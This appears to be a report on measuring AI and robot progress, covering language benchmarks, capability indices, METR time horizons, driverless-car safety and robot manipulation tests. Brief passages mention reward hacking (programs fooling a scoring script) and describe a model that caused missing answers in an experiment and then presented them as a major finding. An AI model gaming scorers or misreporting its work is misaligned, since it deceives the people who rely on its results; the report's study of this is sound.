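| GLUE, short tasks on the meaning of sentences | 2018 | 80.5% (BERT, 2018) | 88.5% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 87.1% |
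| SuperGLUE, harder tasks of the same kind | 2019 | 71.5% (BERT, 2019) | 90.3% (DeBERTa, 2021) | 89.8% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86.4% (GPT-4, 2023) | About 90% (experts, estimated) |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 2023 | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) | About 70% (experts) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, research-level questions in many fields | 2025 | 8% (best model, 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, 2026) | Not measured |

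Models passed the human score on GLUE little more than a year after its release. The benchmarks that replaced it required more knowledge and longer reasoning, so they gradually moved away from testing language understanding in the narrow sense. A GLUE task might be to decide whether one sentence follows from another. GPQA includes questions on organic chemistry, where the chemistry is harder than understanding the wording.

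MMLU and GPQA offer four answers to each question, so random guessing scores 25%. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU corresponds to being able to answer 25% of the questions, and GPT-4's 86.4% to 82%. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU questions in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, so a model that answered every question correctly would still score below 100%. Scores can also be too high, because questions posted online can end up in a model's training text.

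The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam was designed to stay difficult for models longer than earlier tests had. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected questions from about a thousand specialists, tried them on leading models, and kept those the models got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. The score was low partly because of how the questions were selected. A model scores lower on questions chosen because it got them wrong than it would on a random set of equally hard questions.

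By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools such as web search. The 8% was scored without tools, so a fairer starting point is the 26.6% that OpenAI's Deep Research system scored with web browsing in early February 2025, days after the exam came out. From there the odds of a correct answer rose eightfold, to 2.9 to 1, which is three doublings at seven months each. From 8%, or odds of 0.087 to 1, they rose 33-fold, which is about five doublings in 21 months, or one every four months.

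Parts of the answer key are unreliable, so it is uncertain how much room for improvement remains. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and concluded that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. A model that keeps improving on such questions may partly be learning what the question writers believed.

### One index from many benchmarks

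Each of these sets separates models for only a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out how to join such short records into a long one. They assign each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores flatten near 100% for models far above that point and near zero for models far below it. In between, the score rises steeply with capability if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, and gradually if they range from easy to very hard.

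The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose models A, B and C were released in that order, and an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. If A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and B scores 88%, B is 2 units more capable than A, because 1/(1 + e⁻²) is 0.88. If B scores 12% on the hard benchmark and C scores 50%, C is 2 units more capable than B. C is therefore 4 units above A, and the formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark and A would score 2% on the hard one.

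Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores to estimate about 250 unknown numbers. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which noun a word refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, that multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.55, or about 1.7, each year. As with Elo ratings, linear growth on this scale means exponential growth in the odds.

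Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of the same calculation, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without extended reasoning. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, a much larger model without extended reasoning, scored 138 almost two years later. The first reasoning model on the frontier line, o1-mini, had already scored 137 in September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026.

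The two rates cover different kinds of model as well as different periods. When Epoch AI split the data by date alone, it found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but warned that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a further analysis, it found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML had only a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a change. Alternatively, progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that developers had begun to train for, and benchmarks may contain many such tasks.

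Small gaps in the index mean little. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, a width equal to half a year of progress at the current rate. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 164 points, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166 in October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The trend is steadier than the rankings. A line that starts at o1-mini and rises 14 points a year reaches 166 in October 2026, close to the leading models' scores at the time.

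A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and set a record of 170 on mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. They judged a single scale good enough for a first attempt. Such a scale is reasonable for tracking the frontier over years, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two models for a particular job.

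### Time horizons on software tasks

Unlike index points, the time horizon has an everyday meaning, because it is based on how long tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. One slow worker distorts this less than an ordinary average.

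A model then makes six attempts at each task, with software tools and a limit on how much it can write. Reviewers look for cheating, such as a program that fools the scoring script without doing the work. METR finally fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the index, to the results. If a task takes a person a time t, the model's horizon is h and the slope is b, then:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

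At t = h the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%. That point on the curve is the 50% time horizon.

For example, a model might have a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so b × log₂(h/t) is 1.2 and the model succeeds 77% of the time. On an eight-hour task, which is two doublings longer than the horizon, it succeeds 23% of the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 minutes, about a fifth of the horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks that take a person 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result.

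A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier version of the test. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

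METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the time horizon measures software work and not language understanding as such. A model has to read instructions in English to do the work, but it can fail for many other reasons. The people in the study also came to each task cold, as a new contractor would, and an employee who knew the code would often be quicker. (METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons.)

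METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for those released since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 and 17 per year, respectively. The 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of three and a half minutes, compared with two hours for OpenAI's o3 and five hours and twenty minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

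Part of the apparent acceleration came from changes to the test. The revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, which lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by a third to more than half, depending on the version, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones made the trend steeper. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 days, and the new figure for that period still falls within this interval. Both sets of tasks also show faster growth after 2024. The acceleration is therefore fairly well supported, but the 89-day figure should carry less weight than the longer-term averages.

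Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their index's capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons and found that the scores accounted for 85% of the variation. Their rate of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. The agreement is only a partial check, because the two measures are not independent. Both favour tasks with answers that a program can verify.

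### The 16-hour ceiling

By 2026, METR's test had too few difficult tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the other 26. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time) is near or beyond the longest task lengths in the test, and a few results can change it greatly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found in March that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

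In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an early test on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. The results looked roughly on trend. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not take over research projects lasting several weeks.

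Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues revised the test in November, adding much longer tasks and some that need judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026; Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Growth continued on tasks that a program can check. However, when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar" and those of models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

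Naam (2026) makes a sharper criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing horizons extrapolated from the index with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. For the best models in September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is nearly 27 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes.

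The gap is real, but 80% is a demanding threshold for messy work. If 15% of the jobs employees hand over are impossible for the model at any length, perhaps because a password is missing or the request makes no sense, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible jobs to succeed at 80% of them all. In the worked example above, that cuts the 80% horizon from 24 minutes to under five, even though the model's abilities are unchanged. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as an objection, could explain a factor of five, but a factor of 33 would need some further explanation. Horizons on tidy software tasks clearly overstate the length of the jobs a company can safely hand over.

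### Guessing and real work

Most exams give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a mark on average by guessing, so training a model for high scores also trains it to guess. If exams deducted one mark for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's average score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

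Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests models, measures this habit with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it does not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, a rate of 60% means that it gives 24 wrong answers and admits 16 times that it does not know. A model with the same 60 right answers and a rate of 10% gives only four wrong answers, but an ordinary exam would give both models the same mark.

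Epoch AI staff gave models 11 tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% of the required points. The paper counts this as failure because an editor would have sent every piece back. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about those models' abilities.

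Models did better on clearly defined tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This kind of progress is useful to track because once models can do a task acceptably, a person no longer needs to redo it. An improvement from 50% to 65% on a task that models still fail saves much less work, since someone has to find the mistakes first.

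*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November. None met the standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

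## What can robots do reliably at work, on roads and in homes?

A language model that falls short of an employer's standard can still save time, because an editor can correct or reject a bad draft. A robot's mistakes are harder to undo. It can't restore a plate it has broken, and a driverless car that stops in the wrong place blocks the street. How useful a robot is outside the laboratory depends on its reliability, speed and cost, and on how well its skills transfer to new objects and places.

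Small differences in reliability matter a great deal. A warehouse robot that picks 600 items an hour needs help six times an hour if it succeeds 99% of the time, but only once every 100 minutes at 99.9%. Speed matters less, because robots don't need to rest, but longer hours only partly make up for slowness. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, and they argue that a 20-hour working day compensates for this. At a quarter of human speed, however, a robot does only five hours of human work in 20 hours. It has to reach 40% of human speed to match an eight-hour shift.

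Speed also affects cost. One humanoid robot model made by Figure, a Californian company, costs about $130,000. If a robot lasted three years, working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, it would do about 5,500 hours' worth of human work, at $24 an hour before electricity, repairs and supervision. At half human speed, it would cost $12 an hour.

A demonstration video is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. If a robot succeeds at a task 20% of the time, its makers have an 89% chance of filming at least one success in ten attempts, and can publish only that one. They can also speed up the footage or have someone steer the robot from off camera. Rivière and Denain watched bedroom-tidying clips that ran at up to ten times real speed, and a plant-watering robot that did not seem to be acting on its own. The key-turning robot in their review found the right angle without looking at the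 keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. An uncut hour of footage is better evidence because it includes the failures.

### Epoch AI's assessment of 14 tasks

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain sorted 14 tasks into five stages for Epoch AI. They considered only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they repeat a fixed routine. For each task they judged the best robot available, whatever its shape. They chose tasks that had economic value, required skills with other uses, and had been demonstrated or deployed enough to assess. The last condition probably makes the field look slightly more advanced than it is, because it leaves out work that nobody has tried to automate.

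| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the required skills work in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
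| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work for real, in a limited area or role | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Production deployment | Commercial use has proven its value | Picking and placing varied goods; underwater inspection |

Picking goods in a warehouse is the only manipulation task that robots do in production. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, moves items as varied as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it cannot handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to move it into place first. Robots in such warehouses are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. These figures come from interviews with roboticists, not published measurements, but a warehouse would be unlikely to keep a robot that failed much more often.

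Package sorting is one stage behind food delivery. In an uncut one-hour video, a humanoid robot made by Figure turned parcels so that scanners could read their barcodes, and it handled soft plastic packages more gently than boxes. The company claimed 95% accuracy. The robot worked at about a quarter of human speed, and Figure did not show it handling other kinds of package.

Assembly work is much less advanced. The closest a robot has come to building furniture was at Berkeley, where one held planks in position while a person did all the screwing. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. Robots have done better at inserting cables when the connectors are rigid and easy to reach. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types without a failure, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids attach connectors on flexible cables at human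 speed with 99% reliability, but they do this at an open workstation, which is less cramped than the inside of a PC.

Robots that only have to travel do better, because small errors in position rarely matter. A ten-centimetre error would make a robot miss a glass it was reaching for, but is usually harmless when a robot is crossing a room. Submersible robots inspect pipes and cables commercially, and mining companies run thousands of driverless trucks. Delivery robots bring meals to paying customers in parts of several cities, although wheeled ones occasionally get stuck in the road.

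### Deployments since February 2026

Companies have since built and sold many more humanoids. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year to that point, according to the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues. Many of those robots probably serve partly as attractions, so the shipments are weak evidence of progress in manipulation.

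Factory and warehouse deployments are smaller. Figure's older humanoids worked at a BMW plant, and Figure redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics after learning where they broke down. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that 40 of the newer model now work there. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla began making its Optimus robot there in October. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said customers could receive the robots in 2027. GXO, a warehouse operator, plans to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

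HumanoidMegaHub also reports that Amazon runs a large new robot model on 500 of its robots. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its buildings, most of them with little autonomy, so the new model controls about one in 2,000. These deployments move humanoids further into the pilot stage, but they do not show that humanoids can do varied manipulation work as reliably as Vulcan picks goods.

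### From desert races to paid driverless rides

Driving has the longest public record of any robot task outside the factory. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles started. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.4 miles before it got stuck. In October 2005 DARPA held a second race, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and all but one of the 23 starters beat the previous year's best distance. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, averaging 19 miles an hour.

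The robots followed a route that DARPA had marked out in advance, with no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. A public service on city streets took another 15 years. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and the project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

For much of that time the usual measure of progress was miles per disengagement, the average distance a test car drives before its safety driver takes over. California has required companies to report these interventions since 2014. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) records that Waymo's distance rose from 5,600 miles to 11,000 in a year. By 2020 it was 29,945 miles, according to Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). In 2025 it was 19,234 miles. The distance fell during the years in which Waymo removed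 the driver and expanded from city to city, which suggests that it doesn't measure driving ability.

In the same data, Waymo looks far worse than Amazon's Zoox, a smaller rival. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, puts Zoox at 60,682 miles per intervention in 2025 and Nuro, another developer, at 646. Zoox had only 20 interventions in 1.2 million miles, so the 95% interval for its figure is wide, from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Even the low end is well above Waymo's figure, so chance cannot explain Zoox's lead.

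More likely, the companies were counting different things. Safety drivers decide when to take over, and a cautious company will tell them to do so early. One company may test on difficult streets while another repeats familiar ones. The rule covers only testing, so paid driverless trips don't count. As a service matures, its routine driving therefore disappears from the figures, and the rest may be tests of new software or new areas. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

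Under rules California adopted in April 2026, companies must report data including miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and cases where a car becomes stuck (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). These should be harder to influence through instructions to safety drivers.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

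Crash rates are a better measure because they cover the finished service and can be compared with those of human drivers. But people leave many crashes unreported, while driverless-car companies have had to report even minor scrapes. To correct for this, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read the companies' reports of 736 crashes and kept only the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police.

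IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 crashes in the roughly 50 million miles Waymo drove without a driver from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people driving in the same places, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because none of them publishes its driverless mileage.

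Waymo's own figures cover more driving, with 271.3 million miles completed without a driver up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had on the same kinds of street. It raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, with three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

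Such a large difference, found by two methods, is unlikely to be an artefact of the data. But it applies only where Waymo chooses to operate, which is on urban roads it has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. The data on deaths alone are also limited. Americans have about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only three or four in 271 million miles.

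### The size and cost of the driverless service

Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A Bloomberg breakdown, cited in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, adds up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest markets. By late October, the company had passed 300 million driverless miles (Fraga 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). Baidu's service in China was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week a year earlier.

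The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million Waymo rides in California in September, 50% more than a year before. But there were fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, partly because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Almost 48% of the miles its cars drove in the third quarter were without a passenger.

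Waymo also still relies on remote staff, who assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. This differs from a safety driver grabbing the wheel, and a car that stops for remote help may be in no danger. But the help adds running costs that a crash rate doesn't measure. Joshua Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Other projects in the division account for some of the loss, but driverless taxis have not yet proved as successful economically as they have in safety.

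### Homes and the problem of transfer

A taxi company can map a city before its cars take passengers, and a warehouse can arrange its shelves to suit the robot, but a household robot has to work with whatever it finds. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot policies, considers this the biggest challenge in robotics. The robot must pick up an unfamiliar spoon by the handle, even from under a pile of dishes, and put dirty clothes in the laundry basket rather than on the bed.

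Rivière and Denain also identify poor transfer of skills to new settings as the main obstacle to deployment. A skill that doesn't transfer is useful only where the robot learned it, and in a factory a simpler machine built for that one job will usually do it better. They found evidence that laundry and tidying skills transfer to new homes and objects, but very little for other chores. Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied bedrooms after training on data from about 104 homes, though they often needed more than one try.

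Robots could do only part of some other chores. Figure's robot could load a dishwasher but could not handle forks and knives. No robot had taken a full bag out of an indoor bin, tied it and carried it outside, and cooking robots relied on people to peel and chop the ingredients. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time in a set of challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson, which included spreading peanut butter and using a key. Holson had expected some of these tasks to require a sense of touch, but the robots had only cameras, and he admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. However, the robots learned each task from hundreds of runs under human control, so the results are little evidence of how they would do on tasks they had not practised.

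In September 2026 Figure ran the largest test so far of humanoids in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco, where robots running its new policy, Helix 2.5, tried to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, bedding and towels were new to them. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

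*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent (腾讯科技), explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and that it failed if a person had to step in for safety. Because errors accumulate over a chore, a robot that handled each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time would clear the whole room in only 56% of its attempts.

Figure also tested a version of the policy without its initial training on a large collection of recorded human behaviour, keeping everything else the same, including the practice on the three chores. That version succeeded 9% of the time, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The odds of success were about 13 times as high with the initial training. Figure ran the test itself, but the comparison is fair and the effect is too big to be luck.

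Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with over 90% reliability would find a large market even at $20,000, about the cost of weekly visits from a professional cleaner for two years. Going from a 56% success rate to 90% means raising the odds of success sevenfold, from 1.3:1 to 9:1.

### Folding towels from 2010 to 2026

Folding towels is a good test of robot control because towels have no fixed shape. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* notes that there is no single correct place to grip one, and that a small slip of a finger can make the cloth bunch up or fall. Researchers have also worked on the problem long enough that there is a record of earlier attempts.

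In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at Berkeley had a two-armed robot fold towels it had not seen before. The robot picked each towel out of a heap, turned it in front of its cameras until it found two neighbouring corners, then stretched it out and folded it on a table. It succeeded in all 50 trials but took nearly 25 minutes per towel on average, and the video that made it famous ran at 50 times real speed.

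| Year | Robot and setting | Time per item | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Berkeley's robot, unfamiliar towels in a laboratory | About 25 minutes | 50 out of 50 |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding, crumpled garments in a laboratory | Under 2 minutes | 93% |
| 2025 | DYNA-1, napkins over 24 hours | About 100 seconds | 99.4% |
| 2026 | Helix 2.5, towels in unfamiliar homes | Over 75 seconds | 56% across three chores |

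SpeedFolding, by Yahav Avigal and colleagues, used a neural network to choose where two arms should grip the cloth and when to fling it flat. Earlier systems had folded three to six garments an hour. DYNA-1, from the company Dyna Robotics, folded more than 850 napkins in a day without human help. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% of the towels passed inspection. A single robot would have had to fold a towel every 39 seconds around the clock to do that much work. Robots can therefore already fold towels commercially, as long as the towels are uniform and are brought to the robots.

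Helix 2.5 took more than five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). That is up to 20 times as fast as the Berkeley robot, so the time per towel halved about every four years. A person needs perhaps 15 seconds per towel, so robots have gone from about 100 times slower than people to about five times slower.

The success rates do not form a trend. The Berkeley robot succeeded in all 50 trials, which are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to 6%. Its record still looks better than Figure's, but it worked under easier conditions. In 2010 it stood at a table in one laboratory and could take as long as it needed, while Figure's robot had to walk through a stranger's home, fold the towel on the furniture it found there and put it in a basket.

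## How fast is robot control improving on tests?

Robot policies are easier to compare in a simulator than in the towel-folding trials, because researchers can give every policy the same objects in the same places and repeat each task thousands of times. Yang and colleagues combined results from simulated benchmarks into the first estimate of how fast robot manipulation is improving. General-purpose language models with no robot training now compete with specialised policies on some of these tests, and several teams have tried the language models on real robot arms.

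### Four benchmarks on one scale

The study covers 44 policies released between December 2022 and October 2026, which made 395,092 attempts at 212 test cases. A test case is a task under particular conditions, so picking up a standing can and picking up one on its side count separately. The tasks come from four benchmarks. In the table, a benchmark counts as saturated once the best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the benchmark's tasks.

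| Benchmark | Released | Robot arms | Test cases | Example | Median difficulty, Elo points | Months until saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | One | 40 | Put a bowl in the top drawer | 1,024 | 12 at most |
| SimplerEnv | May 2024 | One | 18 | Put a carrot on a plate | 1,471 | 7 to 21 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | June 2025 | Two | 50 | Stack two blocks | 1,524 | 0 |
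| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | June 2025 | Two | 50 | Lift a pot | 1,932 | 16 |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | Two | 54 | Pour balls into a vase | 2,250 | Not yet |

Nineteen of the policies ran only one benchmark, but the other 25 ran at least two and so connect them. Ho and colleagues linked language benchmarks in a similar way, using average scores. Yang and colleagues work with individual tasks instead. If p is a policy's expected score on a task, their basic model is:

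p / (1 − p) = capability / difficulty

A policy with a capability of 6 has odds of 3 to 1 on a task with a difficulty of 2, so it scores 75%. On a task with a difficulty of 12, its odds are 1 to 2, so it scores 33%.

Developers complicate this by tuning their policies to each benchmark, usually by training them further on that benchmark's examples. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, is a policy that succeeds in 97% of its attempts on LIBERO but almost never on RoboDojo. The full model therefore multiplies capability by a tuning factor for each policy on each benchmark. The factor is above 1 where the policy does better than its general capability would suggest. OpenVLA-OFT's factor is about 44 times as large on LIBERO as on RoboDojo, and it ranks only 38th in general capability.

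To check the scale, the team hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on other benchmarks. Over 61 cases, the predicted mean score was off by 6.8 points on average. Using the other policies' average on the same tasks as the prediction gave an error of 11.9 points.

The predictions were good between benchmarks with the same number of robot arms and much weaker otherwise. For example, predicting RoboTwin scores from LIBERO alone gave an error of 12.9 points, worse than the 10.1 from using the simple average. Only 13 policies have scores on both a one-arm and a two-arm benchmark. RT-1, the best policy of 2022, was tested only on a one-arm benchmark, and the best policy of October 2026 only on a two-arm one, so comparing them depends on the weaker predictions between one-arm and two-arm benchmarks.

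### Growth since 2022

A straight line through all 44 policies rises by 171 Elo points a year, with a 95% interval from 116 to 238. Since a gain of 120 points doubles the odds of success, the odds doubled every 8.5 months on average. At that rate, a score of 50% on a typical task would rise to 73% in a year.

The top policy in the study, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite from the company X Square Robot, is about 18 times as capable as RT-1. It would score 95% on the apple-and-drawer task that RT-1 completed about half the time. It scores 52% on RoboDojo's task of pouring balls into a vase, where RT-1 would score about 5%.

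Most of the gain in the best policy is very recent. Between RT-1 and G0.5, which the company Galaxea released in June 2026, the highest rating rose by about 70 Elo points a year, so the best policy's odds of success grew fourfold in three and a half years. They then grew more than fourfold again in just over four months. Since June the highest rating has risen by about 730 points a year, ten times as fast as before, and the doubling time for those odds has fallen from 21 months to two.

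The faster pace is estimated from eight record-setting policies, with an interval of 536 to 1,323 points a year. RoboDojo also came out in July 2026, just as the trend steepens. Developers started tuning policies to it at once, and scores on a new benchmark often rise quickly at first. Five of the seven policies that set records after G0.5 were tested on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate general skill from tuning. However, RoboTwin's randomised scenes had been available for over a year when the best score on them rose from 46% to 76% between August and October 2026. RoboDojo's novelty cannot explain that rise, so some of the acceleration is probably real, though the tenfold figure is rough.

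Forecasts depend heavily on the period they extrapolate from. If the pace since June continues, the best policy will match RoboDojo's median task in January 2027 and saturate the benchmark around September 2027. A straight line through all twelve record holders since 2022 reaches the median task only in March 2029.

### Assumptions behind the scale

If most policies score lower on RoboDojo than on LIBERO, either RoboDojo's tasks are harder or developers have tuned their policies to it less well. More trials cannot show which explanation is right, because multiplying every difficulty on RoboDojo and every policy's tuning factor there by ten would leave the formula's predicted scores unchanged.

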